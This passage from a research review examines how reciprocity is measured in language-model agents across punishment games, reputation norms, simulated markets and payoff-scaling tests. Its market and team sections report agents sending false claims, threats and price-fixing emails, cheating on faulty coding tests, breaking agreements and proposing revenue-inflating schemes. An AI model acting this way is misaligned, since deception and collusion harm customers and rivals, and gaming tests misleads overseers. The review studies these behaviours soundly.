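Third-party punishment becomes direct evidence of negative reciprocity when used as a baseline. Suppose three members of a group give 10 tokens each and the fourth gives nothing. The contributors earn 22 tokens each and the free rider earns 32. If the free rider had also given 10, each contributor would have earned 26, so the free riding cost each of them 4 tokens.

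In one treatment, the agent is one of the three contributors. In the other, it is an outsider who happens to have 22 tokens and watches an identical group. In both, it can pay 1 token to take 3 from the free rider, and the game then ends. Then

negative reciprocity = points assigned as a victim − points assigned as an observer

An agent that assigns 5 points as a victim and 3 as an observer assigns the extra 2 because the loss was its own. Envy can't explain the difference, because the free rider is 10 tokens ahead of the agent in both treatments. Competitiveness and a general rule against free riding can't explain it either, because they apply equally in both. Cox used the same kind of subtraction for kindness.

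A model can also punish more as a third party than as a group member. Telling it that it is an observer may lead it to act like a judge, and a model trained to play down its own interests may not punish a harm to itself that it would punish if done to others. The prompt should show the contributions before asking for the punishment decision, because people punish less when they have to commit in advance, and models might too.

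### Punishment written into the prompt

Some studies of punishment can't measure whether agents are disposed to punish, because the prompts tell them whether to do it. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) had eight agents built on Llama 3 70B play a game in which groups of four eat out and split the bill. Ordering the cheap meal counted as cooperation and ordering the expensive one as defection. Each agent's prompt contained one of four strategies from an older mathematical model. One was to always cooperate and punish defectors. Agents given another, the "moralist" strategy, were also told to punish those that failed to punish.

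The agents always ordered as their strategies required and punished as required almost as reliably. This shows that they followed instructions well, but it is no evidence of whether Llama 3 would pay to punish anyone if the prompt hadn't told it to.

The rest of the simulation depended on a formula. After each meal, an agent might adopt the strategy of a randomly chosen other, with probability

1 / (1 + exp(own payoff − other's payoff))

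so that it copied someone who had done 2 points better 88% of the time. When being punished cost three or six times as much as punishing, the strategy that began by defecting died out, as the older model predicts. Given those payoffs and that formula, a short program with no language model in it should behave in much the same way.

In two of the six simulations, the prompt didn't specify the costs of punishing or being punished, so Llama 3 had to choose them. In both, the defecting strategy took over the population. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues suspect that the model made its punishments too mild to make agents change strategy.

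## Reputation experiments: cooperation that depends on how a partner treated others

Indirect reciprocity means helping a stranger because the stranger has helped others. Like paying to punish a stranger's wrongdoing, it is a response to how one person treated another. Researchers usually study it with the donation game, in which a donor can pay a cost c to give a recipient a larger benefit b. The recipient makes no choice. Players then change partners and roles, and in a well-designed version the same two never meet again, so a recipient can't repay a donor. A donor who helps always loses c, and gains something only if later donors hear about it and favour people who help.

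### Whether a refusal can be justified

In 1998, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed image scoring as a way for donors to choose. A player's score rises by one point with each act of help and falls by one with each refusal, and donors help only recipients whose score is high enough. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, give the condition under which this keeps out players who never help:

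q × b > c

where q is the probability that a donor knows the recipient's score. Helping costs c, and the good score it earns brings in b only when the next donor knows about it. If b is twice c, donors must know the score more than half the time.

Image scoring penalizes justified refusals as much as selfish ones. Suppose Ana refuses to help Ben, who has never helped anyone. Her score falls just as it would if she had refused a generous person, so the next donor may refuse her. Players who help everybody avoid this penalty and do at least as well as players who help only those with good scores. Once players who help everybody become common, players who never help can exploit them.

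Ana does nothing wrong under Robert Sugden's older rule, called standing. Everyone starts in good standing and loses it only by refusing to help someone who is also in good standing. Theorists have since studied many such rules, most of which label people either good or bad. The table shows the label a donor receives after each possible act. Simple standing is a version of Sugden's rule that ignores the donor's own past.

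| Rule | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | **Bad** |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | **Bad** |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | **Good** |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | **Good** |
| Leading eight | Good | Bad | Varies | **Good**, if the donor was good before |

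Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa identified the norms known as the leading eight. According to *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, a population that adopts one of them cooperates almost fully and resists invasion by other strategies. A norm of this type gives a verdict of good or bad for each of the eight combinations of the donor's reputation, the recipient's reputation and the act. The leading eight share five of these verdicts. Helping a good recipient is good and refusing one is bad, whatever the donor's own reputation (four verdicts), and it is good for a good donor to refuse a bad recipient (one verdict). Each of the remaining three verdicts can be good or bad, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 norms. Simple standing and stern judging are among them, but image scoring isn't.

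### How people treat helpers and refusers

*Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* (Milinski, 2016) describes the best-known human experiment, which Milinski and Claus Wedekind published in 2000. Eight groups of ten Swiss students played under pseudonyms. In each of six rounds, every student was a donor once and a recipient once. A donor could pay 2 francs to give the recipient 4. Donors saw every choice the recipient had made so far and knew the recipient would have no chance to repay them. In seven of the eight groups, recipients who got money had a higher average image score than those who got none.

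This result fits both standing and image scoring, because someone who often refuses will usually have refused some good people. To separate the two, Milinski and other colleagues secretly instructed one player in each of 23 groups never to help. Refusing this player lowers a donor's score by a point under image scoring but is harmless under standing. The other participants penalised such refusals almost as often as image scoring predicts, and much more often than standing predicts. Donors seemed to expect this, since they made up for refusing the instructed player by refusing others less.

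Milinski suggests that standing requires too much information. To know whether a refusal was justified, a donor has to know whether the person refused was in good standing, which depends on whether that person's own last refusal was justified, and so on. A donor who is missing any part of this history can't judge the refusal, whereas a score of +15 is still clearly positive if a few acts go unseen.

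People are also undecided when an experimenter asks them directly for a verdict. In *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*, participants in Japan, 200 of them in the first experiment, rated donors who had helped or refused good and bad recipients. They judged refusing a bad recipient to be neither justified nor unjustified. A language model that departs from the leading eight norms may therefore be behaving much as people do.

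### Acting, judging and being watched

*Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates* describes a social norm as an assessment rule for assigning reputations and an action rule for responding to them. The two rules need separate tests because an agent might approve of Ana's refusal to help Ben but still help Ben itself.

Experiments can also test whether an agent helps more when others will hear about it, a difference that self-interest can explain. In an experiment that Milinski reviews, Dirk Semmann and colleagues gave each player two pseudonyms for a public goods game. Only one carried over to a donation game, where a good reputation could earn the player money. People contributed much more under that pseudonym.

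These motives can be hard to separate. *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions* analyses 16 action rules. Each rule specifies whether to help in four situations, which differ in whether the act is public and whether the recipient is good. In the table, C means helping and D means refusing. The reputation effect is the rate of helping good recipients minus the rate of helping bad ones, and the audience effect is the rate of helping in public minus the rate in private.

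| The agent helps | Public, good | Public, bad | Private, good | Private, bad | Reputation effect | Audience effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good partners | C | D | C | D | 1 | 0 |
| Anyone, if watched | C | C | D | D | 0 | 1 |
| Good partners, if watched | C | D | D | D | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good partners always, bad ones if watched | C | C | C | D | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last two agents get the same pair of scores, although one never helps in private and the other always helps good partners in private. Researchers should therefore report all four rates. The best evidence of indirect reciprocity is how differently an agent treats good and bad partners in private, because helping in private can't improve its own reputation.

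### What a visible score can reveal

Jung and colleagues measured both effects in the five small open models they also used for repeated play. Each trial was a single prisoner's dilemma against a stranger. The prompt showed the stranger's past moves and a public score, equal to cooperative moves minus defections. A history of C C C D C, for example, came with a score of +3. In half of 1,000 trials, the researchers told the model that future opponents would see its choice, and in the other half that its choice was anonymous.

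| | Reasoning models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation with high scores (+3 to +5) minus low scores (−5 to −3) | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Cooperation in public minus in private | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Cooperation when the prompt gives no score or history | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Both groups responded far more to the partner's score than to having an audience. The difference between the groups is less certain, because there are so few models and the trial set contains only ten prompts without a score. In private, the reasoning models sometimes defected more against partners with a perfect score of +5 than against partners with +4. Jung and colleagues suspect the models were exploiting the most trustworthy partners.

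A gap of 0.53 could have causes other than indirect reciprocity. The partner in a prisoner's dilemma also makes a choice, and a high score suggests that the partner will cooperate. An inequality-averse agent may cooperate with a partner it expects to cooperate, and defect against one it expects to defect, without caring how the partner treated anyone else. The donation game rules out this explanation because the recipient makes no choice. Copying could also produce the gap. The prompt listed past moves as C and D and then asked for C or D, so an agent that repeated the most common letter would produce the maximum gap of 1.

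The cue also leaves out whom the stranger cooperated with or defected against. Without that information, an agent can't apply the standing rule, and an agent that follows image scoring looks the same as one that simply prefers bigger numbers.

An experimenter can fix this by describing what the partner did and to whom. A prompt might say that in the last round the partner could have helped Q and refused, and that Q had earlier refused to help someone in good standing. Crossing the partner's act with Q's record gives four histories, and the rules predict different responses to them:

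| The partner's last act | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped someone who helps | Help | Help | Help |
| Refused someone who helps | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Helped someone who refuses | Help | Help | Refuse |
| Refused someone who refuses | Refuse | Help | Help |

Suppose an agent more often helps partners who refused to help a refuser than partners who refused to help a helper. Both kinds of partner did the same thing, so the agent must be using what it knows about the third party they refused. An image scorer, which considers only whether a partner helped or refused, would treat them alike.

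Distinguishing image scoring from a reaction to numbers requires another treatment, in which the prompt explains that points are penalties for refusing. An agent that still favours the partner with the larger number isn't following any norm. The partners should also have equal balances in every treatment. Otherwise, a partner who refused to help would have more money than one who helped, and an agent that likes to help poorer people would favour helpers for that reason alone.

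### Language models as judges

Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) varied the recipient's reputation in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, but they tested how models judge other people's actions, not how models act. They wrote 43,200 prompts in which a donor helps a recipient or refuses, using names that suggest different genders and cultures and varying the stakes, such as money or food. In each prompt, they also told the model what it already thought of the recipient. The 21 models then labelled the donor good or bad.

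All the models except Llama 2 7B generally judged that helping a good recipient is good and refusing one is bad. They disagreed about bad recipients. Most approved of helping them but varied in how often they excused a refusal, which puts these models between image scoring and simple standing. Claude 3.5 Haiku was close to image scoring and very consistent. Llama 3.3 70B was the only model close to stern judging, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok 2 had no clear rule for bad recipients. Within most model families, newer and larger versions excused refusals more often. Nearly all the models' judgments also changed somewhat when the names in the story changed, and more when its setting did.

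Pires and colleagues simulated how such verdicts might affect a society of 100 players. Each player always helped, never helped, or helped only people with good reputations, and tended to imitate players who earned more. The benefit of help was five times its cost. When everyone shared the same opinion of each player, average cooperation was about 0.96 under stern judging, 0.75 under simple standing, 0.51 under image scoring and 0.24 under shunning.

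Of all the models' norms, Llama 3.3 70B's produced the most cooperation when players shared opinions, but almost none when players formed their own. Disagreements spread under stern judging. If one observer thinks Ben is good and another thinks he is bad, they will disagree about Ana whether she helps him or not, and then about anyone who deals with Ana. Under image scoring, two observers who see the same act always agree, which explains why Claude 3.5 Haiku's norm held up better.

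GPT-4o's norm was close to simple standing but sustained little cooperation, because the model sometimes gave a good label to donors who had refused to help good people. When the team told four models that their goal was to maximise cooperation, all four moved towards image scoring, which does worse than simple standing in the simulation with shared opinions. The models may have taken "encourage cooperation" to mean "approve of every cooperative act".

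In a later study, *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar leaning in stronger models. They also extended the theory to three-player public goods games, where a contribution benefits everyone in the group, whether or not they deserve it. They checked all 262,144 combinations of a norm and a strategy. The 128 most successful share a rule they summarise as "all good, help; one bad, halt". A player should contribute when both of the others are good, and a good player should withhold when exactly one of them is bad. The case with two bad partners hardly matters, because a rare free rider in a cooperative population will nearly always meet two good players.

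Wei and colleagues then asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro whether an act was acceptable in each of the 12 possible situations, 50 times each. Given only the rules and the players' reputations, both models approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding almost regardless of who the partners were, as under image scoring. Both models approved of withholding more often when given either of two longer prompts, one describing what the leading eight have in common and the other asking for rules that sustain cooperation and deter free riding. The change was largest when both partners were bad. When exactly one partner was bad, the models approved of a good player withholding in only a minority of cases, and Wei and colleagues call them overly forgiving.

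That verdict is relative to a theoretical ideal that the people in Milinski's experiment didn't meet either. The wording may also have favoured contributing. The team replaced "cooperate" and "defect" with the neutral labels X and Y, but the prompt defined X as voluntarily shouldering a personal burden to enable a shared outcome, which sounds admirable whatever the label. The 50 repetitions add little because the temperature was 0. The tests date from late 2025 and cover no model released in 2026. Still, the failure persisted when one prompt nearly stated the two-player answer, so missing background knowledge can't fully explain it.

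### Groups of agents that track reputations

The experiments described so far test one decision at a time. Others let a group of agents build reputations. In an influential early experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, 12 agents, all using the same model, played 12 rounds of a donation game in which the recipient received twice what the donor gave up. No two agents met twice. The six richest agents survived to the next generation, and six new agents wrote strategies after reading the survivors' strategies. This continued for ten generations, with five runs per model.

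Donors saw what the recipient had last given and to whom, what that person had given before that, and the same for one step further back, which is enough to apply a norm like standing. Average wealth, which rises with giving, grew over the generations for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not reliably for Gemini 1.5 Flash, and it fell slightly for GPT-4o. Even Claude's groups failed in two of five runs. In those two runs, the first generations gave 44% and 47% of their resources, compared with 50% to 54% in the runs that succeeded.

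Shortening the chain to one act weakened the growth of cooperation for Claude and eliminated it for Gemini. Vallinder and Hughes offer two explanations. The longer chain may allow more complex norms, or it may just tell donors more about how much people in the group usually give. One of the strategies they print supports the second explanation. An agent from Claude's tenth generation based its gift on a weighted average, with 76% of the weight on the recipient's last gift, 19% on the previous person's and 5% on the one before that, then added 19 percentage points. Suppose the recipient had given 30% and the earliest person in the chain 50%. The agent would give 59.5% if the person in between had given 80%, but 46.2% if that person had given only 10%. The recipient therefore gets less after giving little to an ungenerous person than after giving little to a generous one, which is the opposite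 of what a standing rule would do.

Cooperation could also have grown without any reward for good reputations if Claude tends to write more generous strategies each time it revises old ones. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge this possibility, and *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) includes a neutral condition in its own experiment to address it.

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, built a reputation system and then removed parts of it. Twenty agents ran on GPT-4o mini, some with prosocial profiles and some with selfish ones. They wrote short assessments of themselves and each partner, with a score from −1 to 1. They could also gossip, and they chose whom to stay in contact with. The table shows the cooperation rate in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs each of a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary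 energy-saving programme and an investment game.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Without gossip | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Without reputations | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Without either | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

Written reputations clearly made a large difference, and gossip added little further effect. But the agents could meet the same partners again, so much of the effect may be direct reciprocity, with the written records helping agents remember how those partners had treated them. Agents could also drop bad partners, which raises the cooperation rate even if nobody becomes more willing to help. About 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving scenario was positive. Ren and colleagues contrast this with human gossip, but 85% of the group took part, which left little to criticize.

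Gossip mattered far more in an experiment where agents had no other source of information. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), agents played a donation game in which no pair met twice. Only the recipient saw what the donor did, and in the gossip condition the recipient then posted a public message in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Every prompt told the agent that it was self-interested, far-sighted and rational. These are the shares of donors who helped when the prompt described the game as endless, averaged over five runs:

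| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.36 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| o4-mini | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.00 | 0.69 |

Helping can be the selfish choice here. An agent that always helps, in a group that helps everyone with a clean record, alternates between paying c and receiving b. If it values each round at γ times the round before, its total is

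−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c) / (1 − γ²)

which is at least zero when γ is at least c/b. An agent that refuses gets nothing from then on. The prompts set γ at 0.99, high enough for helping to pay. When the game had a known last round, helping no longer paid, and the models that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models (the last four in the table) mostly refused even with gossip, while some of the chat models went on helping. The reasoning models also helped less when the prompt lowered γ.

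Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models respond more to incentives than chat models do, but aren't inherently less cooperative. The averages support this: with gossip, the four reasoning models helped 85% of the time and the four chat models 87%. But the reasoning models' help is harder to interpret as reciprocity, because it looks like an investment in their own reputations, which the prompt had asked for.

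The team also added an agent that never helped and never posted messages. The others helped it less and less as word of its refusals spread. This shows that they used the gossip, but not that they thought refusing this agent was justified. Since only recipients post messages and this one stayed silent, nobody could report the donors who refused it. A stronger test would let the agent complain, so that donors who refused it risked their own reputations.

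In this experiment, turning gossip on tells donors how the recipient has behaved and also makes them aware that others will hear about their own choice. An experimenter could separate these effects by running two more conditions. In one, donors read messages about the recipient, but their own choice stays secret. In the other, donors read nothing about the recipient, but the recipient reports their choice to others. A purely self-interested agent would refuse everyone in the secret condition, whereas an agent that practises indirect reciprocity would still help recipients who had helped others.

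## Records of agents in simulated markets and other long interactions

In a laboratory game, the experimenter decides in advance which move is cooperative and how much a player gives up by making it. An agent running a simulated business has a wider range of actions, such as writing emails, setting prices, selling stock to its rivals and paying its bills, sometimes late. A researcher looking for reciprocity in its records has to decide which messages and deals count as kind or unkind. The researcher also doesn't assign the partners' behaviour at random, so agents that meet a cheat may differ in many other ways from agents that don't.

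### A year of competing vending machines

The most detailed evidence comes from Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), who analysed 20 runs of Vending-Bench Arena in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*. In this simulation, usually four agents run rival vending machines at the same location for a simulated year. Each agent starts with 500 dollars and pays a daily fee of 2 dollars. Agents can send each other money, products and private emails. They are told to run the business profitably, with no mention of deception or collusion. The 13 models came from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

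The agents exchanged 2,583 emails. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified an email as misaligned if it contained a threat, manipulation, an attempt to coordinate retail prices or a false factual claim. Pooling orders to get a supplier's discount counted as neutral. A program also checked factual claims against the simulator's records. Of the emails, 12.6% were misaligned. About 65% of these contained false claims, and about 21% involved collusion.

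Li and colleagues then checked whether the sender of each email had received a misaligned one from the same counterparty among the previous five. If so, the odds that the new email was misaligned were 1.65 times as high. For an agent that would otherwise send misaligned emails 10% of the time, this means a rise to about 15.5%. The sender's own earlier misconduct was a separate predictor of about the same strength (1.64), and the counterparty's remained at 1.63 with both in the model. The association also held in narrower comparisons:

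| Emails compared | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.65 | 1.25–2.18 |
| Same sender in the same run | 1.39 | 1.02–1.91 |
| First 180 days only | 1.97 | 1.39–2.77 |
| Before any agent left the market | 1.51 | 1.00–2.25 |

### Retaliating or joining in

A misaligned reply to a misaligned email can be cooperation rather than retaliation. An agent that proposes fixing prices harms customers but offers its rival higher profits. If the rival accepts, it is cooperating, yet both emails count as misaligned. Agents' promises also suggest that misaligned emails were not always hostile. Agents kept 56.9% of the promises to send money or products that they made in misaligned emails, compared with 31.5% of those in neutral emails, though the misaligned emails contained only 58 such promises.

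False claims raise another difficulty, because an agent can resent a lie only if it recognises one. Most of the false claims concerned past payments or deliveries. If two agents lose track of who paid for what, each may send the other a false account without meaning to retaliate. Li and colleagues had a classifier read summaries of the agents' reasoning. It confirmed an intention to deceive in none of the 131 emails with false claims that it could check, and a misaligned intention, mostly collusion, in 33 of the other 87. Even deliberate misconduct need not come from a grievance. Eugene Soltes, who studied misconduct in the same simulation, told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that agents deliberately colluded on prices and withheld refunds to raise profits.

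Splitting the results by type would help, because answering a threat with a threat looks like negative reciprocity, while accepting a price-fixing proposal looks like a deal.

### Why one email may not have caused the other

Even if every misaligned email were hostile, the association could have other causes.

One possible explanation is shared circumstances. For example, two agents may both run short of stock in the same month and both start misleading people. Low stock raised the odds of a misaligned email by a factor of 1.58. Comparing each sender only with itself in the same run removes lasting differences between runs, but not the effect of a bad month. Misaligned emails also became rarer over the year, which could create an association by itself. Li and colleagues largely dealt with that by adjusting for time, which left the odds ratio for the association at 1.60.

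The agents may also have been alike from the start. The association fell from 1.65 to 1.39 within sender and run, which suggests that some of it came from differences between senders. But two rivals could still treat each other badly all year for reasons unrelated to each other's emails. A comparison within each pair of agents would be stricter.

It can also be unclear which agent started an exchange. If agent A misleads B by email on Monday, B misleads A on Tuesday and A misleads B again on Wednesday, A's second email looks like retaliation even though A started the exchange. Including the sender's own past conduct in the model addresses much of this problem.

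Finally, the classifier read each email separately, with the models' names hidden, so an earlier email could make it judge a reply more harshly only if the reply quoted or repeated that email. The result also held when the team counted only earlier emails with high-confidence labels (1.70), or only those with verified falsehoods or explicit collusion (1.58). Missed cases are a bigger concern, because in a check of 50 emails the classifier caught only 57% of those that one researcher had labelled misaligned.

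Li and colleagues describe their results only as associations. Reshuffling the partners would be an easy further check. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) disrupts the matching of partners in data from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to see whether its results change. With the vending emails, a researcher could replace each counterparty's messages with those that another rival sent in the same week. If the odds ratio barely fell, that week's circumstances would be a more likely cause than the particular partner.

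### Inserting a message at random

Assigning the counterparty's message at random could settle the question. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) did this in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* with 420 teams, each made up of three agents and a scripted teammate. The agents had coding tasks that they could not finish honestly, because one of the five tests contradicted the instructions. The teammate either wrote that it had cheated to pass its own faulty test, wrote that it had left the test failing and reported it, or stayed silent. Agents cheated 66.2% of the time when the teammate said it had cheated, 55.7% when it said it had reported the test, and 62.9% when it stayed silent. The differences were small partly because some models behaved the same way whatever the teammate wrote.

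The teammate's cheating did not harm the other agents, so they had nothing to retaliate for. Its example alone made cheating more common. A harmful email in a market could also encourage bad behavior by example, so the experiment needs to control for that effect as well as for financial loss.

Simulations make such controls easy, because an experimenter can save one at a chosen moment and run several copies that differ in a single event. Suppose an agent has just paid a scripted rival for 20 cans:

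| What happens next | What the agent experiences |
|---|---|
| The rival delivers the cans | The baseline |
| The rival adds 10 cans as a gift | A kind act and a gain |
| A warehouse error adds 10 cans | The gain alone |
| The rival keeps the money and sends nothing | An unkind act, a loss and a bad example |
| The warehouse loses the cans | The loss alone |
| The rival delivers but says it cheated someone else | The bad example alone |

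The rival then asks to buy other stock that the agent holds. The agent's business closes that night and the rival's continues, so the agent has no future dealings to protect and no use for unsold cans. The agent knows from the prompt that the rival will pay in advance and accept any price up to 3 dollars a can. A selfish agent charges 3 dollars whatever happened earlier. Charging less costs the agent money and helps the rival, while refusing to sell hurts both. Researchers can measure reciprocity from these prices and refusals, without a classifier to interpret emails. If the agent charges less after the gift than after the warehouse error, it shows positive reciprocity. If it refuses more often after being cheated than after either the loss or the bad example, that is good evidence of negative reciprocity.

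An experimenter could also keep the share of misaligned replies as the outcome. To have an 80% chance of detecting a statistically significant rise from 10% to 15.5%, the experimenter would need about 575 independent replies per treatment. The saved simulations should come from many different runs, since copies of one run share the same history.

Smaller experiments have already scripted a partner's conduct. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), two agents repeatedly choose a number x, and higher numbers are less cooperative. An agent's profit changes with its own number at the rate

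15 − 2 × own x − other's x

so its most profitable choice is (15 − other's x) / 2, and any other choice costs it the square of the difference. When the experimenters raised the partner's number to 5.625, the agent chose 5.0 instead of the most profitable 4.69, at a cost of only 0.1. When they lowered the partner's number to 2.5, it chose 3.75 instead of 6.25, at a cost of 6.25. In the last round, however, it simply took the most profitable option, which suggests that its earlier restraint was an investment.

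*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) comes closer to real commerce by having models act as customers or suppliers under written contracts. When a scripted counterparty defected, the models defected in return in 89.5% to 100% of the relevant games. But as suppliers, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also defected in up to 42% of games against a cooperative customer, so some of the apparent retaliation would probably have happened anyway.

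### Broken promises and accepted schemes

Several other records include counts of misconduct but don't relate it to what the partner did first. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) had models play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and conquest, and compared their promises with their moves. Average betrayal rates ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi K2. In a later vending contest, reported by Vending Times, Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Sol had proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Some of Claude's 11 violations may have been responses to a rival's breach, but the total doesn't show whether they were. To find out, a researcher would need the date of each breach and the rate at which each model broke agreements its partner was still keeping.

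In other studies, researchers choose an agent's partners but don't control what those partners do. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulated a coffee supply chain with two competing roasters that had the same revenue target, and varied the model running one of them. GPT-6 Astra proposed that the two firms sell goods back and forth at inflated prices so that both could report more revenue. Claude Sonnet 5.5 always refused, while other rivals often accepted. Misconduct therefore depended on the partner, but a firm that accepts a scheme that helps both firms at once isn't returning a favor.

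Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD* compared five simulated worlds of ten agents that differed only in the models used. According to Security Boulevard's *researchers left ai agents alone in a virtual town* (2026), Claude agents were peaceful among themselves but turned to intimidation and theft when they shared a world with other models. They might have been retaliating, copying the other agents or competing for resources. Checking who first stole from whom would help distinguish these explanations.

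### When "reciprocity" means a mutual link

In network science, reciprocity is the share of one-way links that also run in the opposite direction:

reciprocity = links with a reverse link / all links

The measure ignores what the agents did, and usually the order in which they did it. It counts the two links as reciprocal if A insults B and B later asks A an unrelated question, but not if A does B a favour and B repays it by helping A's friend.

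*Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) uses the term in this sense. In its simulated labour market, 25 agents hire each other for tasks such as coding and data analysis. The share of trading links that ran in both directions was far above the 8% expected by chance, which the paper interprets as agents seeking out trusted partners. But a coder and a data analyst may hire each other because each needs the other's skill. The market could support a better test, because the hiring agent inspects the work and then pays between half and all of the agreed price. A researcher could check whether agents that a partner had underpaid for good work later underpaid that partner more than they underpaid others.

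*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) found network reciprocity of 19.7% in Moltbook's first three and a half days, while *Let There Be Claws* (2026) found 1.0%. The definition of a link may explain much of the gap. Holtz counted replies to any content, so an agent that answered a comment on its own post created a mutual link. *Let There Be Claws* counted only comments on another agent's post. Holtz's figure also depends on whether one counts links or pairs of agents. His 70,145 links joined 63,246 pairs, so 6,899 pairs had links in both directions. These mutual pairs contain 19.7% of the links but make up 10.9% of the pairs.

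Frequent replies aren't necessarily favours either. *MoltGraph* (2026) found a pair of accounts in which one had replied to the other 137 times and received 123 replies, but two programs set to answer every message would also produce this pattern. People may also be making the decisions behind many accounts. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) classified accounts by how regularly they posted. Only 15.3% looked autonomous, and 54.8% looked as though people were prompting them.

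Measuring the content of replies comes closer to measuring behavioural reciprocity. *MoltNet* (2026) found that hostile early posts in a thread led to more conflict in later replies, but that agents tended to disengage rather than escalate. Disengaging might be a mild form of negative reciprocity, since the agent withholds attention without giving anything up. However, a divisive topic could cause hostility throughout a thread, and the later replies may come from agents that nobody had attacked.

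A field experiment on Reddit offers a way around these problems. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) used accounts that appeared to be humans or bots to give users symbolic awards. Some awards came with praise, and others came with an explanation that the user had won a random draw. Researchers could repeat this on a network of agents and count how often recipients did something for the giver. Comparing the two kinds of award would show whether recipients did more for a giver that had chosen them.

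## How the measures change with wording, payoffs and memory

A reciprocity score depends on the prompt as well as the model, and an equally reasonable prompt might have given a different score. Rewriting the prompt can test for this, but many rewrites also change the game. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, for example, Affonso used four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. A player who defects while the other cooperates earns 5 points in the standard version and 7 in the harshest. In the harshest version, two players who took turns exploiting each other would average 3.5 points, more than the 3 they would earn by always cooperating. A model that cooperates less in that version may simply have understood the payoffs. People's cooperator types also change when the payoffs do, for much the same reason.

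The strongest tests therefore change something that should have no effect on behaviour. If behaviour changes anyway, that is evidence that the score depends on the prompt.

### Multiplying every payoff by a constant

In standard game theory, multiplying every payoff by the same positive number should not change behaviour. A player who prefers 5 points to 3 should also prefer 500 to 300, so each player ranks the outcomes the same way and has the same best choices.

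Han and colleagues tested this prediction in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, using their ten-round games between copies of five commercial models. The prompt presented the prisoner's dilemma as a criminal interrogation with penalties to minimise. They multiplied the basic penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10 by ten numbers, from 0.01 to 1,000. They tested each scale in five languages and with all four pairings of a "cooperative" and a "selfish" persona, and ran each combination ten times per model, for 10,000 pairs in all.

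The table gives each model's cooperation rate at the scales where it cooperated least and most. The persona gap is the cooperation rate under the "cooperative" persona minus the rate under the "selfish" one, in percentage points. "Small" covers the two scales at which no penalty exceeds 1.

| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Persona gap, small penalties | Persona gap, larger penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
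| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% | −22.2 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% | −13.5 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% | −45.6 | 22.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% | 49.4% | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% | −44.1 | −30.3 |

Grok's cooperation rate varied by 63.6 percentage points across payoff scales. Some gap between the highest and lowest rates would appear by chance even if scale had no effect, so Han and colleagues shuffled the scale labels 2,000 times to see how large a gap chance would produce. Only a few shuffles produced a gap as wide as Claude's actual one, and none did for the other four models. GPT and Grok became more cooperative as the penalties grew, while Qwen became slightly less so. The average rate across the five models moved by only 15.4 points, which hides much of this variation.

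At the smallest penalties, all five models cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish. Qwen and Grok did so at larger penalties too. Because the game was presented as an interrogation, the models may have taken "cooperative" to mean willing to confess, which betrays the other suspect. That wouldn't explain why the effect reversed in Claude and Gemini as the penalties grew. Repeating the experiment with a different story would test this explanation.

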